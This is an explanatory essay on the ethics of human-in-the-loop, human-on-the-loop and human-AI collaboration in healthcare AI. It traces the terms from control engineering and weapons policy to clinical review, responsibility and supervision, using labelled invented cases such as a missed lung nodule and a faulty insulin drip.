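# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-AI collaboration in the ethics of healthcare AI

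## What is "the loop", and where do these terms come from?

Ethicists, engineers and regulators use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-AI collaboration to describe a person's role alongside an AI system in healthcare. In the most common usage, a human is in the loop when they must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, and on the loop when the AI acts without prior approval while they monitor it and can intervene. Human-AI collaboration is a looser term for people and AI both contributing to one task, such as a diagnosis. Writers define all three terms in conflicting ways, which matters in practice because each term suggests what the clinician does and therefore who should be accountable when a patient is harmed.

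In an invented radiology case, a 61-year-old woman has a chest CT scan for a persistent cough. An AI tool analyses the images and drafts a report, which mentions an old scar and no suspicious nodules. A radiologist with many scans to read that afternoon looks through the images, rewords the sentence about the scar and signs the report. Ten months later, a second scan shows a tumour. The first scan shows a nine-millimetre nodule at the same spot, which neither the tool nor the radiologist reported. The case raises the question of who decided that her lungs were clear.

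The radiologist signed the report, but the sentence that reassured everyone came from software the hospital had chosen, perhaps so that its radiologists could get through more scans. According to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026), an article on AI in gastroenterology, traditional medical ethics assumes that clinical decisions come from identifiable professionals who can explain and justify them. A report with several makers doesn't fit that assumption well. People use the loop terms partly to address this problem, since a named person at a known point in the process gives others someone to ask. Here the radiologist was in the loop because the report could not enter the record without a signature. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026), a review of the field, makes the stronger claim that such an arrangement guarantees that responsibility for the final interpretation stays with the radiologist,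 which is a lot to rest on a word borrowed from engineering.

### The control loop and the supervisor

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, suggest that "loop" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a process at a desired state. In a control loop, a sensor measures the process, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator carries out the correction. The next measurement reflects the correction's effect, and this feedback makes the system a loop. In automated insulin delivery, for example, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, a pump delivers it, and the next reading reflects the dose's effect.

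A person can take the controller's place. Someone closes the loop by hand when they read a glucose meter, work out a dose and inject it, or when they fly an aircraft by watching the altimeter and moving the stick. Engineers began to describe such people mathematically in the 1940s, using the same kinds of equations they already used for machines. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of the field from 1940 to 1985, Sheridan (2020) credits Tustin in Britain and James, Nichols and Phillips in the United States with the first models of the human operator in the control systems of tanks and aircraft. In 1965 McRuer and colleagues added that operators adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way even when the machine changes. Engineers therefore had to model the two together. The pilot is a "human in the loop" in the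 most literal sense, because no correction reaches the aircraft if the pilot lets go.

Computers changed the person's position in the loop. In Sheridan's account, the operator first works on the task directly, then through displays and controls, and then with a computer that improves the displays and carries out short sequences unattended. At the next stage, the computer can also answer the operator's queries as a decision aid, or close the loop itself through its own sensors and actuators. Sheridan puts both at the same stage, but in medicine they are very different, because a decision aid leaves the action to the person.

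When the computer closes the loop, the person becomes a supervisor, an arrangement Sheridan calls supervisory control. The supervisor plans the task, programs the computer to carry it out, monitors its execution, diagnoses failures, takes over when necessary and learns from what happened. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied this arrangement for remotely operated underwater vehicles. When signals travel slowly, an operator at the surface cannot make every small correction to a mechanical arm on the seabed, so the vehicle has to make the fast corrections while the operator sends instructions and watches the results. A person with diabetes who sets a glucose target, checks a phone now and then and suspends the pump before a run has a similar job.

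The term "on the loop" developed from this idea, and Methnani and colleagues describe the human on the loop the same way, as a supervisor who steps in only when needed. Engineers also speak of an "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which an operator who has left the work to automation loses skill and loses track of the situation, and is then poorly placed to take over when the automation fails. Aviation has another, potentially confusing use of "human-in-the-loop", for simulations in which real people take part in a simulated task. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration has air traffic controllers try out new automated procedures on simulated flights.

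### From control to permission: weapons policy

The debate over autonomous weapons did much to spread the three-way division into in, on and out of the loop. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by the human's part in their actions. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input or interaction. The report adds a qualification that matters well beyond weapons: if a human is formally on the loop but the supervision is very limited, the weapon is effectively out of the loop and counts as fully autonomous.

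The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in the same month, using different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared the two sets of terms and found that they only partly correspond. The directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" corresponds to a human on the loop, but its "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates "human in the loop" with the directive's semi-autonomous category. That category depends on whether a human selected the target, so it includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch. The person in this loop makes one choice and has no further part, a role closer to that of a radiologist signing a report than a pilot flying a plane.

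The concern behind the term changed as it moved from engineering to policy. Control engineers want to know whether a process stays on target, while the weapons debate is about who authorises an irreversible act. Later writers on AI ethics mostly have this second concern in mind when they call for a human in the loop.

Military use of these terms is still changing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the text, and their story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes it as describing present systems as "human in the loop" because "a human initiates actions". The doctrine envisages future systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Outlook India's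 *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that the loop terms are not universally agreed legal classifications, so international law cannot settle their usage. If being in the loop means initiating the action, it is unclear whether a radiologist who signs a draft written by software is in the loop.

### Training a model and reviewing its outputs

Machine-learning researchers also use "human-in-the-loop" to describe people who help to build a model. Radiologists, for example, mark tumours on old scans for software to learn from, or correct a model's trial answers to guide later versions. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes two such techniques. In active learning, an algorithm selects the most informative cases, often those where the model's predictions are least certain, and sends them to an expert for labelling, so the expert can skip many easy ones. In reinforcement learning with human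 feedback, experts' evaluations of a model's outputs become part of its training. The review also uses "human-in-the-loop" for radiologists who check and edit AI outputs before these enter a patient's record.

A labeller slightly influences the treatment of many future patients but cannot intervene for any one of them. A reviewer can correct the model's mistake for the patient whose scan is on the screen, but the model will repeat it on later scans. A vendor could truthfully advertise a tool developed "with radiologists in the loop" even if no radiologist checks its results in use, and a hospital could have a careful reviewer check a model that no clinician helped to build.

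Some writers mix the two senses. Methnani and colleagues define the human in the loop as someone who influences every decision cycle of a running system, but illustrate this with experts who supply knowledge while an algorithm is learning. The senses are easy to mix because one action sometimes fits both. If the hospital stores a radiologist's correction and the developer later retrains the model on it, the correction protects one patient and also changes the software. Arguments about who is responsible for a missed nodule, though, nearly always concern the reviewer.

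### The European definitions of 2019

The loop terms are established in European AI policy through the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A High-Level Expert Group wrote the guidelines and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight, for which the group names three approaches.

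The guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. The group adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". For example, software that recalculates the risk of sepsis every fifteen minutes for thirty patients on a ward produces 2,880 scores a day, and no nurse could consider each of them. According to Methnani and colleagues, even a person who has time may lack the information or options to influence each decision effectively.

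Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. Human-in-command is the broader capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any given situation. Someone in command may decide not to use the system, set how much discretion people keep while using it, or make sure that a person can override its decisions.

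These definitions differ from the military ones. Human Rights Watch required a human command before an in-the-loop weapon could act, whereas the European group requires only that a human be able to intervene in every cycle. A system that proceeds by itself unless a clinician stops it could therefore be in the loop under the European definition but on the loop under the military one. The European definition of on-the-loop also includes work done at the design stage, which makes it similar to the training sense of human-in-the-loop.

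Human-in-command has no counterpart among the three weapons categories. In a hospital, the people in command of an AI tool are usually different people from those who review its outputs. The radiologist in the invented case reviewed a single output. Command belonged to whoever chose the tool, decided which scans it would draft reports for, and could withdraw it. A radiologist may have no say in these decisions.

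The guidelines are not binding, and Recital 27 of the EU AI Act recalls their seven requirements as non-binding principles alongside the Act's own binding rules. They also did not settle the vocabulary. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the field still lacks standard terms and describes a taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber that adds humans over, under and along the loop. The review calls monitoring by a human on the loop "optional", a weaker requirement than either Human Rights Watch or the European group set. Some health-system research, including *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026), uses on-the-loop for staff who may review an action only after it has happened.

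### Five senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" is as ambiguous as "who is in the loop?". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish several meanings of the first question. With one adjustment to the paper's use of "accountability", five senses cover most of the disputes about clinical AI.

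| Sense | What it asks | Example from the missed nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What brought the outcome about? | The tool's draft and the radiologist's signature both contributed to the late diagnosis. |
| Role-based | Whose job was it? | Checking the draft against the images was part of the radiologist's job. |
| Moral | Whose act was it, and is blame fair? | The radiologist deserves blame if there was time to study the images and the radiologist chose to skim them. |
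| Accountability | Who has to explain? | The hospital must tell the patient how the report came to miss the nodule. |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face punishment? | A court orders the hospital to compensate the patient. |

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Porter and colleagues require only that something be *a* cause of the outcome, so the tool and the radiologist can both qualify without anyone having to rank them. But people also associate the word "cause" with blame, so NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators not to use it at all.

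Role-based responsibility is forward-looking and concerns what someone is supposed to do. Porter and colleagues think an employer or designer can assign it badly, for instance by giving someone a task they can't practically do with the support available. Their example is a driver who must instantly take over an autonomous vehicle. A radiologist whose schedule allows too little time to check each draft would be in a similar position.

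*Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) gives two conditions for moral responsibility, which many philosophers accept and which go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the decision, and must have understood well enough what it was and what would probably follow from it. Someone who lacked control because of recklessness, or understanding because of negligence, is not excused.

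Accountability has the least stable meaning of these terms. Porter and colleagues use it to mean that someone deserves blame or a demand for apology. Methnani and colleagues use it to mean being answerable for a system's actions, which is the sense used in the table. Being answerable differs from being to blame because a clinician can owe a patient an explanation without having done anything wrong, and people often learn from that explanation whether anyone did.

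Legal liability has its own conditions. In the common-law tort of negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Liability can also arise without any causal contribution from the person who bears it. *What's my role?* (2024) points to vicarious responsibility, as when an employer is liable for an employee's negligence.

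An AI system can have very few of these kinds of responsibility. Porter and colleagues hold that it can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have duties or bear blame or liability, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The other kinds must fall on people or institutions, and many writers assign them to the nearest clinician. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (2025), a scoping review, found that some writers hold humans responsible for adverse consequences because there is always a human in the loop. It also found that the literature sometimes uses "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, which makes this inference look stronger than it is. If the radiologist was in the loop, they had a role and probably contributed causally to the outcome. Further facts are needed to show whether they had enough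 control and understanding to deserve blame, or whether they breached a legal duty.

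## What does a human in the loop do in clinical care?

Judging whether the radiologist in the missed-nodule case had enough control to deserve blame requires knowing what a human in the loop should do. Clinical definitions give only a partial answer, because they mostly agree that someone looks at the AI's output before it affects a patient but disagree about much else.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, by a team at the University of California San Diego, gives the plainest definition, in which a human reviews the AI's output and decides whether and how to use it. A system that warns that a ward patient is deteriorating has a human in the loop, by this definition, if a clinician reads the warning before anyone orders tests or changes treatment. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a US professional society, similarly says in its *Proposed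 Policy Positions* (2026) that people with the right knowledge should make the final clinical choices and use AI for support.

The San Diego definition seems to cover every output the hospital uses. This excludes most patient-facing chatbots, because no member of staff follows every conversation and clinicians see only selected ones. The San Diego team classes these chatbots as human-on-the-loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* sets out two standards. Under the narrow standard, a human is in the loop when the system needs their participation to function, often because they authorise its actions. The broad standard includes any human input with a practical effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance. A chatbot whose staff handle a few escalated calls would probably meet only the broad standard.

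Definitions also differ on whether the human must approve an output or only has the power to stop it. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They count anyone able to change or approve that decision, including some people whom others would place on the loop. The European guidelines of 2019 are similarly broad. The difference matters most when the clinician is busy. Suppose software proposes a lower dose of a blood thinner and nobody looks at the proposal until evening. The patient stays on the old dose all day if a doctor must approve the change, but has already had the new dose by evening if a doctor can only override it.

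Under Crootof and colleagues' definition, a human in the loop can be bad at the job. Even someone who approves everything without reading it counts. Other legal scholars exclude such people by requiring some meaningful influence over the decision. Crootof and colleagues include them because laws regularly put people in the loop without making sure that they can do what the law expects.

Definitions also differ on who counts as the "human". The San Diego team counts only health-system staff, not patients. A person with diabetes who checks and approves every dose an app suggests would be in the loop under Crootof and colleagues' definition, but not under the San Diego team's.

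### One recommendation, step by step

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an ordinary case that shows how much work reviewing an AI tool's output can involve. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

The endocrinologist first has to receive the output, and how it reaches them matters. For this stage, AMIA asks who prompts the system, who gets the result and how the screen presents it. The same calculation may appear as a red banner or as a figure of 33 percent. It also matters whether the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the output. This endocrinologist had already formed one when the flag appeared, whereas the radiologist in the earlier case started from a finished draft and had to notice that something was missing.

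Interpreting the flag means working out how likely this nodule is to be cancer. Suppose the tool catches 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 20 percent of benign nodules, and one in ten nodules is cancerous. Out of 1,000 nodules, it flags 90 of the 100 cancers and 180 of the 900 benign ones, so only a third of flagged nodules are cancers. The endocrinologist also needs some idea of which mistakes the tool tends to make. For example, bright specks in the fluid of a harmless cyst can resemble the calcium specks found in some thyroid cancers. AMIA thinks this kind of understanding is a lot to expect from people trained in medicine rather than computation.

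The clinician then checks whether the output fits the patient. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* (Oliveira, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems typically generalise from the pooled data of many people, while palliative care needs decisions that fit one person's values and changing condition. If the thyroid patient has advanced heart failure and a few months to live, even a correct flag may not justify a biopsy, because a small thyroid cancer usually grows too slowly to matter in that time.

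The endocrinologist then decides whether to accept the flag and order a biopsy, reject it and leave the nodule alone, or do something in between, such as ordering a second scan in six months. Accepting the flag may lead to needless and possibly harmful care, but it probably takes little explaining. Rejecting it requires documentation, reassurance, and a justification for forgoing the biopsy, according to Toro-Tobon. If the tool was right, rejecting the flag also harms the patient. So a clinician who is free to override the tool still has reasons to go along with it.

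Finally, the endocrinologist records the decision. Oliveira and colleagues include documentation and traceability among the responsibilities that ethical guidance should spell out. The record also gives the hospital evidence about the tool, but that evidence is easy to misread. The San Diego team notes that a clinician who barely edits AI drafts may have an accurate model or may not be reading closely. When the clinician and the tool disagree, either may be wrong. In one study the team cites, AI models and human staff both extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the staff were wrong in nearly half of the cases where the two differed. A useful warning can also look like a false alarm, because if it prompts treatment that prevents a patient's deterioration, the record shows a warning and no deterioration.

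### Whose loop is it?

In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist runs the consultation and the tool interrupts. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that "human-in-the-loop" is the wrong name for an arrangement like this. They use that term for systems in which the AI decides and people supply labels, corrections or advice, and "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which a person decides and the AI assists.

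They illustrate this with a physician who prescribes steroid pills to a diabetic patient for the pain of a knee injury. An AI system points out the diabetes and suggests reconsidering the prescription, but the physician decides. The physician might keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain and relief comes first, or change it because the patient never mentioned the diabetes.

Their contrasting example is software that recommends videos. If a user reports an unsuitable video, the software weighs the report along with everything else it is optimising, then selects what to show next. In an AI-led system like this, even an expert's report would be only one input. Only AI-in-the-loop makes the clinician the decision-maker, because the physician's answer to the steroid warning is final.

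How a system should be tested depends on whether the AI or a human makes the decision. Measures such as accuracy suit a system that makes the decision itself. For a human-led system, Natarajan and colleagues want to know how the AI affects its users and outcomes such as patients' health. They therefore consider it essential to run ablation studies, which remove a component and measure what changes. The problems also differ. Designers of an AI-led system have to worry about bad advice from humans, while a physician in charge needs suggestions that make sense and may be inclined to trust only those that confirm what they already thought.

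How a tool is classified depends partly on how the task is defined. Natarajan and colleagues would automate the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, with AI detecting anomalies in data such as MRI scans, but would have a physician choose the treatment plan with AI support. They add that the two kinds of task are usually nested. Identifying drug interactions, for example, is understood well enough for AI to lead, but it is part of a wider process of diagnosis and treatment that a person should lead. Crootof and colleagues make a related point about lifts. Moving the car up and down has had no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

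By Natarajan and colleagues' standard, many clinical tools that hospitals describe as human-in-the-loop are AI-in-the-loop, because a clinician has the final say. They say one mark of a human-led system is that it would exist without the AI. Radiology would, but a radiology department would be harder to classify if it had halved the time it allows for each scan because software now drafts the reports. It could not quickly return to unaided reading with the same staff, and its radiologists may have the final say mainly as a formality.

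### Nine reasons to have a human there

Even when a clinician clearly makes the decision, people may want them involved for very different reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to fill. They don't consider the list complete, and note that one person often fills several roles at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
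| Corrective | Improve the system's results | A risk calculator assumes that transfusion is possible, but the doctor knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | A nurse works out insulin doses by hand after the dosing software crashes. |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An oncologist explains why the team chose the treatment that the software ranked first. |
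| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A doctor meets a patient and listens to them before the hospital refuses a transplant because of a low score. |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Software only presents information, and the physician keeps both the final decision and the responsibility for it. |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | A hospital appoints a reviewer for its triage software mainly so that inspectors will find one. |
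| Friction | Slow the process down | A pharmacist has to approve every opioid increase that software proposes, so doses can't climb overnight. |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | The American Medical Association promotes "augmented intelligence", a term that keeps a place for doctors. |
| Interface | Connect people with the software | A physician turns a patient's vague symptoms into medical terms that the software accepts. |

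The corrective, accountability, warm-body and interface examples come from Crootof and colleagues, and the rest are invented. In the corrective role, a person may adjust a result to the patient's situation, catch plain mistakes, or counter bias. For example, a dermatologist may counter bias by distrusting a reassuring score for a dark-skinned patient because the tool was trained mostly on pale skin.

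A person needs different powers for different roles. Someone there to correct errors must be able to change the result and, in practice, also needs the information and time to check it. The endocrinologist could not check the thyroid flag without the ultrasound images and a few minutes to look at them. Someone there to justify a decision needs insight into how the system reached it but, according to Crootof and colleagues, does not need the ability to change it.

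The powers a human needs to protect a patient's dignity depend on why one thinks a human protects it. On the strong view, a human presence is itself a form of respect, so a kind doctor would be enough, even one who can't change anything. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view easier to accept, on which the human has to make the decision less dehumanising, for example by considering the patient's circumstances or letting them contest the result. The transplant doctor would then need time to listen and some way to act on what the patient says. Being able to add a missing fact and send the case back might be enough, even without the power to overrule the score.

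How much power a human in the loop needs to be accountable depends on the purpose of holding them accountable. Crootof and colleagues think a human may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. If an institution only wants someone to absorb the blame, that person needs no power, and they borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone in this position. The legal scholar Michelle Mello has asked whether the role is fair to a physician who has learned to trust a system that was right the last twenty times, according to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026).

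Problems arise when a hospital expects staff to perform a role without giving them the powers it requires. If doctors are expected to catch an AI system's errors but can only sign off on its output, they can be blamed for errors they had no power to correct. Even people who have the power to intervene may not use it. *Redefining intelligence* (2025) cites research on policing and criminal justice, where the people supervising AI systems often failed to scrutinise them.

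Crootof and colleagues are also suspicious of professions that defend their jobs by citing errors. They want people to say so if the real aim is to keep doctors employed. People could then openly debate other ways to address the errors, such as requiring a better algorithm, and whether keeping doctors in the loop might injure more patients.

### People away from the bedside

Crootof and colleagues tie their definition to a single decision because regulators tend to think that way, but they call this focus misleading. People also choose the training data, design the system and decide where to use it, and the person at the end of the process can only change what the system allows.

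AMIA's proposed terminology includes some of these other people. AMIA cites a 2026 *NEJM AI* article for the observation that many people endorse "human-in-the-loop" but few define it well, and for the argument that humans in the loop are a sufficient safeguard only if people with relevant expertise have authority at the right points in the system. AMIA then proposes four loops, crediting the article for the third and fourth.

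In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to create and refine a tool. Endocrinologists might warn the developers of the thyroid tool about bright specks in cysts, for example. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a similar process at the Moffitt cancer center in Florida, where clinicians contribute at every stage, from wording the prompts that restructure reports to validating models that predict patient outcomes. The clinical loop is the bedside work of receiving and interpreting an output, then accepting, modifying or overriding it.

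In the governance loop, people decide which tools to use where, what evidence to require and which trade-offs to accept. A hospital committee might set the thyroid tool to miss fewer cancers even though this causes more false alarms, which every endocrinologist would then have to handle. In the learning loop, which begins after deployment, people check whether the tool's performance is drifting and whether it works equally well for different groups, manage updates, and take responsibility when the model changes.

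The "human" in the loop now includes patients, committee members and data analysts, many of whom will never meet the person being treated. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) also assigns some of the work of governing medical AI to national bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, and some to hospitals, but observes that much of it still falls to the individual provider.

The practical advantage of the wider view is that if the thyroid tool keeps misreading cysts, someone in the learning loop could notice the pattern, check it against later scans, and have the tool fixed or withdrawn. But the term could become too broad to exclude anything, since people help design every medical AI tool, so AMIA's vocabulary helps only if people say which loop they mean.

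AMIA regards decision support that passes through a clinician as generally lower in risk, and wants the strictest regulation for systems that act on their own. Yet it also insists that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because the clinician has too little information. These positions are in tension: if the check is that weak, it can't justify rating the risk much lower. AMIA partly addresses this problem by also asking for clinical validation, monitoring and disclosure of training data.

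### Practical judgement

Descriptions of roles and loops cover where people should be and what they should be able to do, but not what kind of thinking a clinician contributes. In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) argue that clinicians contribute practical judgement, which they should exercise together with the patient. They develop this idea from the work of the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill.

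Salloch and Eriksen object to the claim, common in writing on medical AI, that clinicians must balance ethical principles, for example by giving up some explainability for accuracy. They argue that nobody has a way to measure principles against each other, and that clinicians usually have to satisfy all of them at once. A doctor can't make up for poor treatment by being excellent at obtaining consent. They prefer O'Neill's comparison with equations, which can often be solved only with enough constraints. In the same way, each principle helps determine what the others require in a particular case. For the thyroid patient, a good explanation might be that the tool compares her scan with thousands of others and that its makers set it to err on the side of caution. She can understand and use this, so the doctor need not choose between an accurate tool and an explanation. Salloch and Eriksen admit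 that some conflicts will remain, such as when managers want an efficient system whose workings are hidden from patients.

Salloch and Eriksen call the other part co-reasoning. They say that patients mainly contribute preferences in shared decision-making, and they want patients to contribute to the reasoning as well, as "fellow workers" who ask questions, test explanations and say things that may be true and relevant. The thyroid patient might ask why the doctor thinks the lump is a cyst, or mention that another clinic drained it twice. Salloch and Eriksen worry about what happens when clinicians ignore such contributions. Some software predicts a patient's risk of misusing opioids, and a doctor who believes the score over the patient may refuse pain relief to someone who needs it.

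Salloch and Eriksen's main claim is that doctors reason better when patients take part. *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare* (2025) misses this distinctive claim and reads them as trying to restore patients' autonomy and as calling for rules that let humans overrule machines. Salloch and Eriksen say that patient empowerment is not their founding principle, and they mention the power to overrule when describing how lawyers use terms such as "meaningful human control".

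Salloch and Eriksen's evidence for this claim is indirect. Clinicians sometimes replace their own better judgement with a machine's recommendation, and the paper reports that making them more accountable or telling them about the problem has had little success. It also cites general research on accountability, which found that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know what kind of reasons. A patient's questions could plausibly have that effect, particularly if the screen shows the relevant data beside the recommendation, but the paper cites no trial in which patients' questions made doctors less likely to follow bad advice.

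The thyroid case suggests that the effect could also go the other way. A patient who hears that a computer rated her nodule highly suspicious may well ask why she isn't having a biopsy. Her doctor then has to justify disagreeing with the tool, but may never be asked to justify agreeing with it. Co-reasoning would counter this only if patients asked for reasons just as insistently when the doctor and the tool agree.

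It also suits some specialties better than others. An endocrinologist sits beside the patient, holding the probe. The radiologist who signed the report on the 61-year-old woman's chest scan probably never met her, and the doctor who gave her the result may not have looked at the images. Salloch and Eriksen see some opportunity for radiology patients to give feedback, for instance on how they deal with uncertain results, but that would not have helped anyone find her nodule.

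They address the objection that co-reasoning asks too much, especially of patients with limited capacity to decide for themselves. They reply that clinicians should adapt it to other concerns such as efficiency, and that some practice already resembles it. They accept that the account is vague about institutions, but argue that screening, surgery and the care of children need different arrangements. They also deny that it would shift blame onto patients, because asking someone to respond to reasons is different from punishing them when a decision turns out badly.

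*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) raises a harder challenge. It reports that AI systems alone can outperform humans using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, which means that human judgement can make the result worse. The article adds that these studies don't capture the breadth and depth of clinical practice, which gives Salloch and Eriksen a reasonable reply. A test case usually comes with the facts collected and the question fixed, while much of the judgement they describe goes into working out both with the patient.

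But a conversational AI system can also ask a patient about an old lump, explain itself in plain language and respond to objections. Salloch and Eriksen describe well what a good clinician does with an AI recommendation, and their account gives hospitals a reason to give clinicians time to do this. It does not show that only a human could do it. The case for keeping a human involved even if the software reasons better needs a different argument, perhaps that patients are owed a person who is accountable to them.

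## What changes when the human is on the loop?

When the human is on the loop rather than in it, the software acts first, and its action stands unless someone intervenes. AMIA's one-page diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* places this arrangement between human approval before action and human-out-of-the-loop, in which the AI decides and acts without human review. In the version Oliveira and colleagues describe, routine decisions take effect automatically, and the person intervenes when a case crosses a preset threshold or something looks abnormal.

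Writers disagree about when the human on the loop monitors the AI. Human Rights Watch used the term for live supervision with an override. The San Diego paper *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses it for review shortly after the AI acts, and the 2019 European guidelines require only general monitoring and a say in the system's design. A hospital could truthfully use the term for any of the three, but they protect patients very differently.

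### One error under three kinds of supervision

Suppose an intensive-care unit uses software that reads blood glucose results and adjusts each patient's insulin drip. At two in the morning, someone draws a sample from a line that still contains sugar solution. The result is far too high, so the software triples the insulin. The patient's real glucose, which was normal, begins to fall, but later samples from the same line are also falsely high.

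If a nurse is watching the drips on a screen and can veto changes, the nurse may notice the jump, stop the increase and take a fresh sample from a finger. The patient then comes to little or no harm. If a pharmacist instead reviews the night's changes at eight o'clock, the pharmacist can correct the dose, but the patient has already had six hours of too much insulin and may have brain damage. If a committee instead reviews the system's results every three months, it might notice the pattern and require a second test before any large increase. That would come too late for this patient, but it would protect every later one, which the nurse's veto would not.

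### What a supervisor needs

The nurse can only help if the error is detectable. A contaminated sample produces an ordinary-looking number, so the nurse needs another sign that it is wrong, such as the previous reading or the patient's condition. Supervisors also tend to see only some cases. The San Diego team describes models that can return "I don't know" when a patient is too unlike the people in their training data, and staff then look at those patients. This saves much time, but it means that the software helps to determine which of its own decisions a human checks, and staff may never see a confident mistake. The team therefore wants hospitals to measure whether the system escalates the right cases, as well as how often it is correct.

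The supervisor must also have time to act before harm occurs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) recommends on-the-loop supervision where humans may decide too slowly and don't need to approve each decision. But a person who is too slow to approve an action may also be too slow to veto it. On-the-loop supervision works best when actions are fast but their harm builds up slowly, as with a drip that becomes dangerous only after running for an hour.

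The value of reviewing an action afterwards depends heavily on whether staff can reverse it. They can cancel a wrongly booked appointment the next morning, but they can't undo a tablet the patient has already taken. The San Diego team judges this kind of review by whether staff find errors "while corrective action remains possible".

Finally, the supervisor needs the authority to stop the system and a safe way to do so. A nurse who has to call the software vendor before pausing the drip does not have a useful veto. Pausing it is also risky for a patient who needs some insulin, so the nurse must know what dose to give by hand. A design committee, by contrast, needs the authority to change or withdraw the software.

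### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

A supervisor can formally have all of this and still be unable to take over, because people who leave a task to automation lose awareness and skill. When the automation fails, they have to work out what is happening and respond at the same time.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which people did a navigation task with advice from an expert system, which then failed. Participants who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause of the loss was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. This suggests that a better screen would only partly solve the problem, because someone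 watching good information still isn't using it to make decisions.

A common example from aviation is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft and did not recover.

In the intensive-care example, the nurse could lose awareness within a shift, and a clear display of recent readings and doses might restore it. The skill of adjusting insulin by hand fades more slowly, and only practice restores it. More reliable software fails less often but also gives the nurse fewer chances to practise, so the nurse may handle the remaining failures less well. The pharmacist who reviews changes in the morning is under less time pressure but still needs to know what a sensible dose looks like.

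### Screening that no clinician reads

Some medical AI already releases results without a clinician's approval. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary-care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in twelve months. No clinician interprets the photographs before the patient gets the result, so the dispute over liability is partly about the manufacturer.

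In the trial that supported authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected about 87 percent of people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 91 percent of those without it. A specialist who examines a wrongly referred patient will find a healthy retina and correct the error, but nobody has a reason to re-examine a wrongly cleared patient until the next screening. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a yearly test offers some protection against a single miss if the patient comes back.

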